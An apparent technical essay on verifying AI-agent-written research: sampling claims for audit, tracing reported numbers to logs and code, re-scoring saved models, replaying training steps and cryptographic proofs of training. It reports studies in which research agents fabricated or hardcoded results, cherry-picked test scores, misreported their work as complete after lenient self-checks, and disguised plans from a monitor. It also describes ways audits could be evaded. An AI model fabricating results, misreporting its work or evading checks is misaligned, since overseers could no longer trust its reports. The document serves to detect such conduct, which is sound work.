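The evaluator should be careful about using the agent's own view of which claims are important or doubtful. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a model rates how much each part of a question influenced its answer and an auditor can test only some of the ratings. If the auditor concentrates on the parts that the model rated highly, the model does better by giving low ratings. A rating of zero avoids the test, while even an honest high rating risks a penalty because the test is noisy.

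In a simulation, a purely self-interested agent reported only 63% of the influences truthfully under this rule. When the auditor set aside 10% of the tests for parts chosen without regard to the ratings, the agent reported about 98% truthfully. Real language models followed the same incentives when they saw the payoffs written out, but much less when they had to work them out from a description of the rule. It is therefore unclear whether current research agents would play down their claims to avoid checks. But the precaution would take only six of the evaluator's 60 checks, used on claims drawn with equal probability from all 190.

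### Errors with a common cause

Many errors in computational research have a shared source, such as one corrupted run or one faulty script. The formula still works if the evaluator draws claims individually. Suppose each of the 12 runs in the truthfulness experiment yields 50 reported numbers and one run is corrupt. A random sample of 59 from all 600 numbers has an over 99% chance of including at least one from the corrupt run. But opening a run's files takes time, so the evaluator may prefer to open one run and check all 50 of its numbers. The chance of finding the problem is then one in 12, about the same as if the evaluator had checked only one number.

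Every check can also fail for the same reason. The figure of 85 checks is based on each error having an independent 70% chance of being noticed. Suppose instead that the scoring script counts blank replies as truthful, and there is a 30% chance that the evaluator's method cannot recognise this kind of mistake. Then no number of checks can raise the chance of finding it above 70%.

Auditors call this nonsampling risk, and the PCAOB standard notes that an auditor may look at every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement. A second kind of check helps more than a bigger sample. Here the evaluator could mark 20 answers by hand, preferably including some unusual ones. If that exposes the fault, a single example casts doubt on every number the script produced. So before counting an error as one in 59, the evaluator should find out what caused it. Separate studies can also share a faulty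 script, which matters to anyone combining their results.

### Deterring an agent from cheating

Spot-checks may also discourage cheating in the first place. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, set out the incentives in a simple model. An agent gains *V* if a false claim passes and loses *L* if the evaluator catches it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating does not pay if

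*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *V*.

The chance of detection, *p*, times the penalty has to exceed the expected gain. For one false number among 1,000 and a sample of 59, *p* is 0.059 at best, so the penalty must be about 16 times the gain. If the evaluator always checks the claim and notices 70% of errors, a penalty of less than half the gain is enough.

Bańka and Chudziak also include the cost of preparing each kind of report. Inventing a run saves 5,000 GPU-hours, which adds to the gain from cheating. (This term has the wrong sign in their paper's inequality, which doesn't follow from the two payoffs above it.) They tested random audits on a pair of agents built on GPT-4.1 (2025), one proposing trades and the other approving them. Few bad trades got through at any level of auditing, so the experiment gives little evidence that the threat of an audit was the reason.

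An AI agent has no salary or reputation to lose, so what would count as a penalty is unclear. During training, a developer can lower the agent's reward whenever a check exposes a fabrication. But that also rewards the agent for fabricating in ways that the check misses, and in Anthropic's study of automated researchers, some agents were already disguising banned plans from a monitor. After training, rejecting a report doesn't change the agent unless someone uses the rejection to update it. A warning in the agent's instructions might have some effect, since Zhang and colleagues' models responded to payoffs they could see. No penalty will prevent a mistake that the agent doesn't know it is making, although it may encourage more careful work.

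Developers are easier to penalise. A client can refuse to pay, charge for the extra checking, publish the failure, or stop accepting the developer's reports. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) analyses penalties that can grow with the payment a report earns, which makes sense when some findings are worth much more than others. But if a favourable safety result allows a company to release a product worth billions, a client probably can't impose a penalty 16 times that amount. The evaluator then has to make detection much more likely by checking the claims behind that result every time.

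## Comparing the report with its code, logs and saved models

Once the evaluator has chosen which claims to check, the evidence that takes the least compute to check is usually in the agent's own files. Tracing a number to a log, or comparing a script with the method section, takes time but no GPUs. Even re-scoring all 12 models from the truthfulness experiment would use only about 120 of the evaluator's 1,500 GPU-hours. All these checks compare the report with the agent's files, so they depend on a log that the agent could not rewrite.

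### What the paper alone leaves hidden

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper. They invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, so that the answers could not have been in either system's training data. Each item is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red". The system has to build a classifier that accepts only the rows that meet every condition.

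The researchers looked for four pitfalls: choosing favorable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting whichever metric looks best, and using test scores to decide which experiment to report.

For the benchmark test, each system chose four datasets from a list of 20 that ranged from easy to hard. The dataset names were meaningless, but the list gave the best previous score on each one. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy datasets, making 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers. When the researchers removed the previous scores, that share fell to 18.0%.

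To test for leakage, one study secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a classifier without access to those labels could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a sample of it or with data of its own, rather than using the test labels, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and did not disclose it in either.

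Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 chose metrics arbitrarily, but neither seemed to hide unfavourable ones. Given two equally valid measures of accuracy, Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based one whenever the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both when it was listed second. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes used its own measure instead.

The evidence of selective reporting was much stronger. The researchers gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked in the same order by their training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidate. The AI Scientist v2 picked the originally top-ranked candidate in 82.0% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It never picked the bottom-ranked candidate before the reversal, but did so in 49.0% of trials once that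 candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's rate for the originally top-ranked candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%.

Luo and colleagues tested how much harder it is to detect pitfalls from the finished paper alone than with the logs and code as well. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. They introduced some of the pitfalls by hand. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each project as containing the pitfall or not. Its accuracy was 51.4% with the paper alone, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 74.0% when it also had the logs and code. The gain was largest for data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%.

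With the full record, the model caught 78.3% of the faults but wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound projects. If 10 projects in 100 had a fault, it would flag about eight of them along with 27 sound ones, so a flag is only a reason to look more closely. Newer models would probably improve both rates, but no model can recover information that the paper leaves out.

### Tracing numbers to the right run

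When an evaluator finds a reported number in the logs, they still have to confirm that the logged value comes from the right arm, dataset and seeds, and that it measures the same thing. Suppose the truthfulness paper gives a mean score of 71 for the changed training on dataset B, and the log contains a 71 for run 8, which is a single seed. If the three seeds scored 64, 71 and 66, the mean is 67 and the reported figure is wrong.

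Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results from 18 AI-written papers and found that 53 lacked support from the right source. The papers came from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. For 47 of the 53 results, the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match was a line recording that one step had taken 1.57 seconds.

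Searching the results file for the value alone accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching entry in the file. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly different values and certifies the original number only if it fits better than all ten. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications.

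The program is reliable when it certifies a number, but its failure to certify one is little evidence that the number is false. The annotators could trace 80 of the 126 results it did not certify, so an evaluator who treated "not certified" as "false" would have been wrong more often than right. It makes sense to accept the numbers the program certifies and trace the rest by hand, starting with those that the conclusion depends on.

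Some errors are small enough for a person to miss. In *VeriLoop*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a program that checks reports for flipped signs, numbers missing from the cited log, and averages paired with the wrong error range. In one of their agents' reports, a sales total of 720.591 should have been 720.587, the sum of the monthly figures in the log. The program wrongly flagged two of the 289 decimals it checked in reports that the researchers had found to be sound. One was the midpoint of two logged values, and the other came from the input data, which the program had not searched. An evaluator can dismiss such false alarms in a minute by doing the arithmetic or opening the input file.

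### Reading the code against the method

A reported number can match its log even when the experiment that produced it differs from the one the paper describes. The evaluator has to read the code to check for this. Working backwards from the number is usually quicker than reading the code from the top. The evaluator finds the script that wrote the number, then the function that computed it, then the data that function used.

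*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists ways an agent's code can depart from its paper, and VeriLoop searches for several of them automatically. In the truthfulness experiment, they might look like this.

| What to look for | How it might appear |
|---|---|
| Hardcoded result | The script that prints the results table contains the number 71 instead of reading it from a file |
| Simulated result | The script adds random noise to a score of 70, and no model answers any questions |
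| Substituted data | Dataset B fails to load, so the script invents questions and carries on |
| Unused method | A function for the changed training exists, but no run calls it |
| Different settings | The paper gives both arms equal training, but one configuration file stops early |
| Leakage | The script keeps whichever checkpoint scores best on the test questions |

*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a conference submission that reported a success rate of 85.5%, supposedly the share of trials in which the system reached its goal. The evaluation script instead added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85. In another submission, the reported gains on real datasets came from a list of scores typed into the code.

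Other discrepancies are harder to spot because the work resembles what the paper describes. Shen and colleagues found a project that credited an improvement to one statistical technique when its code used a different one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that one paper in *Into the Unknown* reports 400 passes through the training data, while the logs show 320. Another describes a model term that the final simulation never applies.

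VeriLoop's searches take milliseconds and need no AI model. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested them, together with the number checks, on 16 finished projects, seven of which had a serious defect. The program blocked five of those seven, one for an irrelevant reason, and two of the nine sound projects. It missed an incorrect formula and a conclusion that went beyond the data, because neither leaves a recognizable pattern in the code. An AI auditor, OpenAI's Codex, found all seven defects and passed all nine sound projects.

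These results probably make the program look better than it is. The researchers created five of the seven defects themselves, and they had seen the 16 projects when they finished writing the program's rules. They also tried the program on 21 new tasks, but all 18 completed reports were sound. That test therefore showed that the code searches rarely raise false alarms, but it could not measure how many new defects they would find.

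### Counting the runs

Tracing the paper's numbers can't reveal an omitted run, so the evaluator compares the list of runs in the approved plan with the scheduler's record, the result files and the paper. If any runs are missing from the paper, the evaluator looks up their scores before trusting the average.

A check that all planned runs finished has to take its list of runs from the plan, not from the agent's scripts. In *Into the Unknown*, an agent built on Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings, but the script that launched its experiments included those models at only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that its experiments were complete, and took the list of expected runs from the same script. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on that result in its later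 reviews.

Lee and colleagues read the transcripts of 64 attempts and found this sort of lenient self-checking in 58 of them, so an agent's own statement that its work is complete is weak evidence. Sometimes the evaluator won't be able to do the count. In 128 of the 135 submissions, files or records that the instructions explicitly asked for were missing or inadequate, including training logs for each seed and plans timestamped before the experiments.

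### Re-scoring the saved models

If the agent saved its models, the evaluator can test them again. Suppose the full test in the truthfulness experiment takes 10 GPU-hours per model. Testing all 12 models then takes 120 GPU-hours, which is 8% of the evaluator's budget and 0.2% of the compute used in the experiment. It makes sense to re-score all of them, because the claim is about the averages of the two arms.

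Before using any GPU time, the evaluator should confirm that each saved model file opens, that its hash matches the one the agent published, and that no two hashes are the same. If two models supposedly trained from different seeds have identical weights, the experiment has fewer independent runs than reported.

The evaluator then runs each model on the original questions and marks the answers with the agent's script. If the settings are the same and the model's answers involve no randomness, the score should almost exactly match the reported one. A large difference means the file, the settings or the reported number is wrong. Marking the same answers with an independently written script costs almost nothing extra, and would show whether the agent's script counts blank replies as truthful.

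A held-out test, with new questions, is more demanding, but its score will vary by chance. For a model that gets 71% right on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points from the original score is weak evidence of a real change. But if the changed models lose most of their advantage on the new questions, the agent may have tuned its method to the old ones.

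There seems to be no large study of re-scoring on its own, but Shen and colleagues describe two cases from ReAgent, their system for auditing agent-written research. One project reported a score of 99.42 on a detection task, and ReAgent got the same score by running the official evaluation in full. Codex took a shortcut to save computing and wrongly concluded that the improvement was unverifiable. In the other case, ReAgent got an image-quality score of 30.66, while the paper reported 32.24. ReAgent could not run the complete procedure because the file that should have held the model's weights was a web page, so it recorded the check as blocked rather than calling the reported score false.

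Missing files are a common obstacle. Of 188 agent-written projects that Shen and colleagues considered, 79 lacked a dataset or checkpoint needed for an audit. Another 13 lacked the code or the report.

Even a perfect match can't show how the agent made the models, or whether it kept the best 12 from a larger batch.

### What large audits have found

FabScore combines several of these checks in an automated audit. A coding agent first extracts every numerical result and figure label as a separate claim. It then reads the code and existing logs for support or contradictions. If that doesn't settle a claim, it runs the relevant code. It gives each claim one of six verdicts: verified, data fabrication, experiment fabrication, result fabrication, no code files, or insufficient evidence. The three fabrication verdicts refer to fabrication of the input data, the procedure and the reported numbers,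 respectively, whether or not it was deliberate.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 AI-generated papers containing 6,978 claims. It verified 50.0% of the claims, found 21.2% fabricated and could not settle 28.8%. Of the fabricated claims, 1,174 concerned the procedure, 206 the reported results and 99 the data. Nearly half of the procedural fabrications replaced part of the experiment with simulated or hardcoded values.

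An evaluator could have found most of the 206 result fabrications without running any code. In 85.9% of them (about 177), the reported number contradicted an existing log or file. Only 10.2% (about 21) were found because re-running the code gave a different number. Part of this gap comes from the method, since FabScore ran code only when reading had not settled the matter, and it had a single GPU.

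The 2025 Agents4Science conference accepted papers with an AI as the main author and used AI reviewers. FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of its submissions, and the AI reviews had raised concerns about only 142 of them (13.8%). Reviews that did catch something usually relied on a contradiction within the paper, and only 4.1% of those reviews pointed to a mismatch with the code.

Human experts checked FabScore's findings in 30 papers and confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications it reported, a precision of 98.6%. They did not look for fabrications it had missed, so its recall, the share of all fabrications that it finds, is unknown. Recall may be modest. The main study used Claude Code as the coding agent. When the researchers used Codex on the same 30 papers, it produced more false positives, but the experts confirmed 270 of its findings. If the two agents divided the papers into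 claims in roughly the same way, Claude Code found at most about half of the fabrications.

The results also differ enormously between sources.

| Source | Papers | Claims verified | Claims unsettled | Claims fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
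| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The overall figure of 21.2% is therefore a poor guide to any particular agent. The accepted conference papers look much better than the rejected ones, but FabScore could not settle two-thirds of the accepted papers' claims. Of the rest, 37% were fabricated. FARS, the newest system, did far better than the others. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models and a more elaborate design may explain this. *FARS* (2026) also describes a review standard that has reviewers compare each manuscript with its code, logs and raw output. Comparing the systems' results can't show which of these differences mattered.

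*Into the Unknown* tested newer agents on harder problems. Scientists who had worked at US national laboratories proposed the research directions and set the conditions a good paper had to meet. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The most common defects were a mismatch between paper and code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had not completed (68). Only two papers presented hardcoded results as computed ones. These agents seem to invent results less often than the older systems in FabScore and to misdescribe real work more often, though the tasks and checking methods also differed.

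The figure of 114 depends on a strict rule and on the choice of judge. A paper failed if it violated even one integrity condition. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the most successful of the nine agents, with 11 of its 15 papers passing. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the same 30. Both judges found OpenAI's agents the most reliable, so favouritism alone is unlikely to explain the ranking.

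Auditing the 135 papers took about 63 hours, or 28 minutes per paper, compared with the roughly 1,943 hours the agents took to produce them.

### When a consistent report is still wrong

Reproducing a paper's results does not establish that its code matches the paper. Shen and colleagues manually audited the 96 projects that had enough material, and 33 of these reproduced their reported results. In eight of the 33, the code did not match the paper. Rerunning the code alone would have missed all eight mismatches, while ReAgent caught seven by comparing the paper with the code.

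A paper, its code and its logs can all agree and still contain an error. One of the defects in VeriLoop's test was a script that fitted a curve in segments and divided each segment's error by the size of the whole dataset. The script ran normally and the report matched its output, but every error figure was wrong. Claude Sonnet missed the mistake in all six of its reviews, while Codex found it in all three. To catch such a mistake, the evaluator can recompute one or two figures from the raw data without using the agent's script.

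Even if the formulas are right, the experiment may be unsuitable. Suppose the agent tried 20 learning rates for the changed training and only one for the usual training. The paper reports this, the code matches, all the runs are in the log, and the saved models reproduce their scores. The changed training may have done better only because the agent tuned it more carefully. An attentive reader would notice the imbalance, but the experiment's files can't show how the usual training would have scored with the same tuning.

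## Replaying sampled steps of a training run

Neither re-scoring a saved model nor reading its logs can prove that the described training produced it. In the truthfulness experiment, the agent could have trained the changed models on extra data that it never logged. Training is a long series of small steps, so an evaluator with the right files can check for this by recomputing some of them instead of repeating a whole run.

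At each step, the training program uses a batch of data to calculate new weights and a new optimizer state from the current ones. The optimizer state is a set of running averages that the update rule carries forward. If a seed fixes the random choices, nothing else should affect the result. An evaluator who has the weights and optimizer state saved after step 40,000, along with the next batch of data, can therefore check step 40,001 without running the first 40,000.

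### What replaying 1% of the steps can catch

Suppose each of the 12 truthfulness runs took 100,000 steps, or 1.2 million in all. Each step then takes 0.05 GPU-hours. Replaying a random 1% of the steps takes about 600 GPU-hours, which the evaluator still has after using 120 on re-scoring.

A step is false if its recorded result does not follow from the declared code and data. If the evaluator checks each step with probability 1%, the spot-check formula gives a 1 − 0.99ᵏ chance of catching at least one of *k* false steps.

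| False steps | Share of all 1.2 million steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 69 | 0.006% | 50% |
| 300 | 0.025% | 95% |
| 459 | 0.04% | 99% |

Replaying sampled steps would almost certainly catch an agent that used a different dataset throughout a run, because the agent would have to falsify about 100,000 steps. It would probably miss a few undeclared batches.

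Each replay needs the training state from just before the sampled step. For a model with 7 billion weights, saving a checkpoint after every step of the 12 runs would take 16.8 petabytes. If the agent saved only 20 checkpoints per run, the evaluator has to replay the whole segment between two checkpoints, which is 5,000 steps and takes 250 GPU-hours. The 600 GPU-hours are then enough to replay two of the 240 segments. If all 300 false steps fall in one segment, the evaluator has less than a 1% chance of finding them, compared with 95% when sampling individual steps.

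### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the basic procedure, partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves the weights at regular checkpoints and records which data went into each batch, with a hash of that data. The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look like a random draw from the declared distribution. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. Then, for each pass through the data, the verifier replays the intervals between checkpoints where the weights moved furthest. A replay passes if it ends within a set distance of the saved weights.

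Jia and colleagues chose the steps that moved the model's weights the most because honest updates tend to be small, so a forger's shortcuts should show up as large jumps. But later researchers found ways to forge evidence that passed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) also points out that proof-of-learning only has to stop forgers who use less computing power than the original run took. An evaluator's aim is broader, because an agent with something to hide might be willing to use more.

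Choi and colleagues call their own goal proof-of-training-data, and they added two defences. One is to derive the random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single character in the dataset changes both. This makes it very hard to invent a second dataset after training that would lead to the same model.

The other defence is a memorization test. A model does unusually well on data it has just seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. The verifier takes a sample of the data that the trainer reports for each segment and measures the model's error on it at the checkpoints before and after. If the trainer used that data, the error should drop sharply between the two checkpoints. This only requires running the model, and with a 1% sample the new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the training.

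In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (weights), the memorization test exposed invented checkpoints and skipped training data that the trainer had reported using. It cannot expose undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Replaying the affected segment reveals the addition, and an unusually large change in the weights may show which segment to replay. An evaluator who can replay only two segments could sensibly pick one at random and one with an unusual weight change. A modest addition to only a few segments would still go undetected, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this could be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The seed defence also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates data as it trains.

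### A certificate made during training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids the storage problem by checking steps during the run. A program on the trainer's machine records every update and immediately repeats about 1% of them, while the necessary data are still in memory. The program produces a certificate that an evaluator can check later using only a single CPU core.

Before each update, the program records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state. It then computes a random-looking number between 0 and 1 from these records and a secret key. If the number is 0.01 or less, the program repeats the update with the declared code and compares the results. The trainer therefore has to commit to each result before learning whether it will be checked. The key changes after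 every use, so the trainer can't keep trying slightly different batches until one avoids a check.

The program signs each record and adds it to a hash chain. The fingerprints before each update must match those after the previous update, which prevents the trainer from altering the weights between steps. The final model's fingerprint must also appear in the chain, so the evaluator can confirm that the certificate belongs to the model being evaluated.

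The fingerprint shrinks each weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed, narrow matrix, and then hashes the product, because recording billions of weights in full at every update would be slow. Suppose a row of weights is (3, 6, 9) and the narrow matrix is the single column (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The product is 1 + 4 + 6 = 11. Changing only one weight changes the product, so a cheat who wants to keep it at 11 has to change at least two, for example by changing the row to (3, 7, 8). With *l* columns, a cheat has to change at least *l* + 1 weights in the row to keep the fingerprint the same.

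To catch such changes, the program also compares one randomly chosen weight each time it repeats an update. The proven guarantee is much weaker here. If a hidden change alters 1% of the weights, a repeated update exposes it only 1% of the time, so each false step has a 0.01% chance of detection. The check would catch at least one of 300 such steps about 3% of the time, and reaching 95% would take roughly 30,000. This weakness may matter little in practice, because when Liu and Sharma tried to optimise a 100-million-parameter model against the fingerprint, every change that meaningfully affected the model's output was detectable.

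They also added, removed and replaced training sequences while checking 1% of updates. Detection rates closely matched the theory, and were nearly 100% when they tampered with enough sequences to poison a model, according to earlier research. To measure the overhead, they trained models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The 2-billion-parameter run took at most 1.19 times as long as normal and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. It split the work between two GPUs, which let the program copy data while they exchanged results. We don't yet know whether the overhead stays that low on hundreds of GPUs.

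A certificate can also help detect whether test questions leaked into the training data. It contains a separate hash of each short stretch of training text, so an evaluator can look up the questions without seeing the rest of the data. This lookup would find exact copies but miss paraphrases.

All this relies on the recording program. In the formal version of the protocol, a cryptographic proof guarantees that this program ran correctly. The working version replaces that proof with an obfuscated program, and assumes that the trainer cannot imitate it, alter it or extract its keys. That is a strong assumption, because the program runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a valid certificate for a run with undeclared data, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They describe this as minimal red-teaming, not a full security audit. An evaluator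 who suspects a capable research agent of cheating would do better to have someone other than the agent control the machine.

### Why a replay needs a tolerance

Liu and Sharma's program repeats each update on the same hardware that produced it, where their training was reproducible to the last bit. An evaluator with different GPUs will usually get slightly different weights, even if the original run was honest. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0 because rounding removes the 1, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies can build up over a long replay. Requiring an exact match would therefore reject honest trainers, but any tolerance could let small dishonest changes go undetected.

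*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company commits to its checkpoints before a random draw selects the stretches of training that a committee will replay. To find out how much tolerance is necessary, the researchers repeated honest training on ten types of GPU.

OVIG compares gradients, which indicate how training would adjust each weight next. At the end of a replayed stretch, the committee computes one gradient from its own weights and another from the company's saved weights, using the same batch. It then compares the differences between the two gradients, percentile by percentile, with three times the largest differences from honest replays. The factor of three is a safety margin. Proof-of-learning uses a single overall distance, which can hide a large deviation in a few weights.

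Su and colleagues falsified 200 of 1,000 stretches of training in several ways, such as leaving out a tenth of each batch or calculating at lower precision than declared. OVIG caught all 200 and rejected no honest stretches. The researchers also tried to change a model's answers to chosen questions while staying just inside the tolerance. On the language model Qwen3-4B, with 2,000 steps between checkpoints, this worked every time against a limit on overall distance but never against OVIG's limits. The same team designed both the attacks and the defence, so an outside attacker might do better.

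OVIG leaves most of the run unchecked. Su and colleagues' cost estimate divides a run of a million steps into 500 stretches, of which a 5% audit replays 25. The audit would miss a single false stretch 95% of the time. They deal with this by making the company pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails the audit. They tested OVIG only on training that started from an existing model. They also warn that a tolerance set for one configuration may not suit a very different one, which matters when auditing an agent that keeps inventing new training methods.

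### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a file showing that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private data involved. With a proof of training, the evaluator would not need the weights or have to trust a program on the trainer's machine. A proof of every step would also expose a single false step, which sampling could miss.

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite a proof system for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving only the 1% sample of the truthfulness experiment would take around 600,000 GPU-hours, ten times as many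 as the experiment itself.

Proofs are slow partly because GPUs are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, while a proof needs exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. One fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one GPU only because the system processes the layers one at a time. Training is harder to prove than a single model answer because it runs for a long time, it often involves randomness, and each step depends on the last (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

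Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They focus on rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which regulators currently enforce by relying on developers' own reports. But Liu and Sharma describe the proposal as a formal sketch that uses dedicated hardware, so evaluators cannot use it today. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favours checking random samples in an isolated facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

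Proving what a finished model scores takes far less computation than proving how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves the model's score without handing over the model. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens (word fragments), the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second, though these timings cover only the main operations and not yet the complete proof. At that rate, 1,000 texts of that length would take about 36 hours on one GPU, which is feasible if a company refuses to share its weights. Such a proof can replace re-scoring the model, but it provides no evidence about the training data or procedure.

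### Settling a dispute between two trainers

In refereed delegation, two parties do the same computation and an evaluator acts as referee. *Refereed Learning* (2025) explains that the approach assumes either that one party is honest or that the parties compete and only one can win. The evaluator does not need to know which party to trust.

Suppose two companies each carry out the same 100,000-step run and commit to a hash of the state after every step. If their final hashes match, the evaluator accepts the result. If not, the evaluator compares the hashes at step 50,000. If those match, the runs diverged later, so the evaluator next compares step 75,000. If those differ, the evaluator compares step 62,500. Each comparison halves the range, and after at most 17 the evaluator has found a step where the companies agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. Recomputing that step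 takes 0.05 GPU-hours and shows which company is wrong.

The evaluator does very little of the work, but someone still has to repeat the whole training run. The method makes sense when a rival company or a regulator has the computing power and a reason to look for errors. Two copies of the same research agent would be a poor choice because they might collude. The method also requires exact reproducibility. If the two parties' GPUs round differently, their hashes will diverge almost immediately and the evaluator will examine a harmless rounding difference. Xia and colleagues cite work that removes such differences between machines.

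Choi and colleagues suggest a related way to narrow the search with only one trainer. The evaluator picks a segment, and the trainer reruns it and saves checkpoints more often. In the truthfulness experiment, the trainer could rerun a 5,000-step segment and save the state every 100 steps. The evaluator could then replay a few of the shorter stretches, which take 5 GPU-hours each, instead of the whole segment, which takes 250. Each replay covers less of the run, so it is less likely to reveal a discrepancy.

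### Comparing the costs

Applying each method's percentage overhead to all 60,000 GPU-hours of the truthfulness experiment gives a rough comparison. Most of the percentages come from much smaller models or from fine-tuning, so the actual overheads could be quite different.

| Method | Extra GPU-hours | Who provides them | What the evaluator relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization and seed tests | 780 | Evaluator | Tests without a proof of security |
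| Certificate made during training, 1% of updates repeated | Up to 11,400 | Trainer | An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine |
| OVIG, 1% of stretches replayed | 1,860 | Mostly a committee | An honest majority on the committee |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | About 60 million | Trainer | Standard cryptographic assumptions |
| Refereed delegation | 60,000 | A second party | At least one honest party |

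The certificate takes far more compute than the 600 GPU-hours for the replayed steps, because the program has to fingerprint every update and copy data in case it needs to repeat one. The trainer provides that compute, which makes the certificate attractive to an evaluator with only 1,500 GPU-hours. But the trainer has to install the program before the run starts. If the evaluator arrives afterwards and finds 20 checkpoints per run, the realistic options are the memorization test and a replay of one or two segments.

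### What a valid certificate leaves open

Even if all 12 runs have valid certificates, the agent may have left out others. Liu and Sharma's protocol gives each attempt its own number and treats an abandoned run as a failure, so an evaluator who issues the numbers can count the attempts. The protocol doesn't record runs that the agent made elsewhere, so the evaluator still needs the scheduler's log to find those. Proof-of-training-data has a similar gap because the trainer adds a number of its own choice to the seed, so it can try several seeds and report the best run.

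A certificate also doesn't show where the starting weights came from. If the truthfulness runs began with an existing model, that model might already have been trained on the test questions. The evaluator should at least confirm that both arms started from the same weights. Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard can record a test's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't verify the scoring.

Replaying every step cannot show that the method works, because the replay would reproduce any bugs or unfair tuning. It would also give the same scores if the changed training had merely been lucky with its three seeds. To tell luck from a real effect, someone has to train models with new seeds.

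## Repeating part of an experiment, or all of it at smaller scale

Re-scoring the 12 saved models and replaying sampled steps would take 720 of the evaluator's 1,500 GPU-hours, leaving 780. One full run of the truthfulness experiment takes 5,000, so if the evaluator wants to train models with new seeds, the new experiment has to be much smaller than the original.

### What to leave out

An evaluator can save compute by repeating only some of the arms, datasets or seeds, by stopping runs early, or by training a smaller model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data, so a model a tenth the size, trained on a tenth of the data, needs about a hundredth of the compute, or 50 GPU-hours per run instead of 5,000.

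| Partial replication | GPU-hours | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
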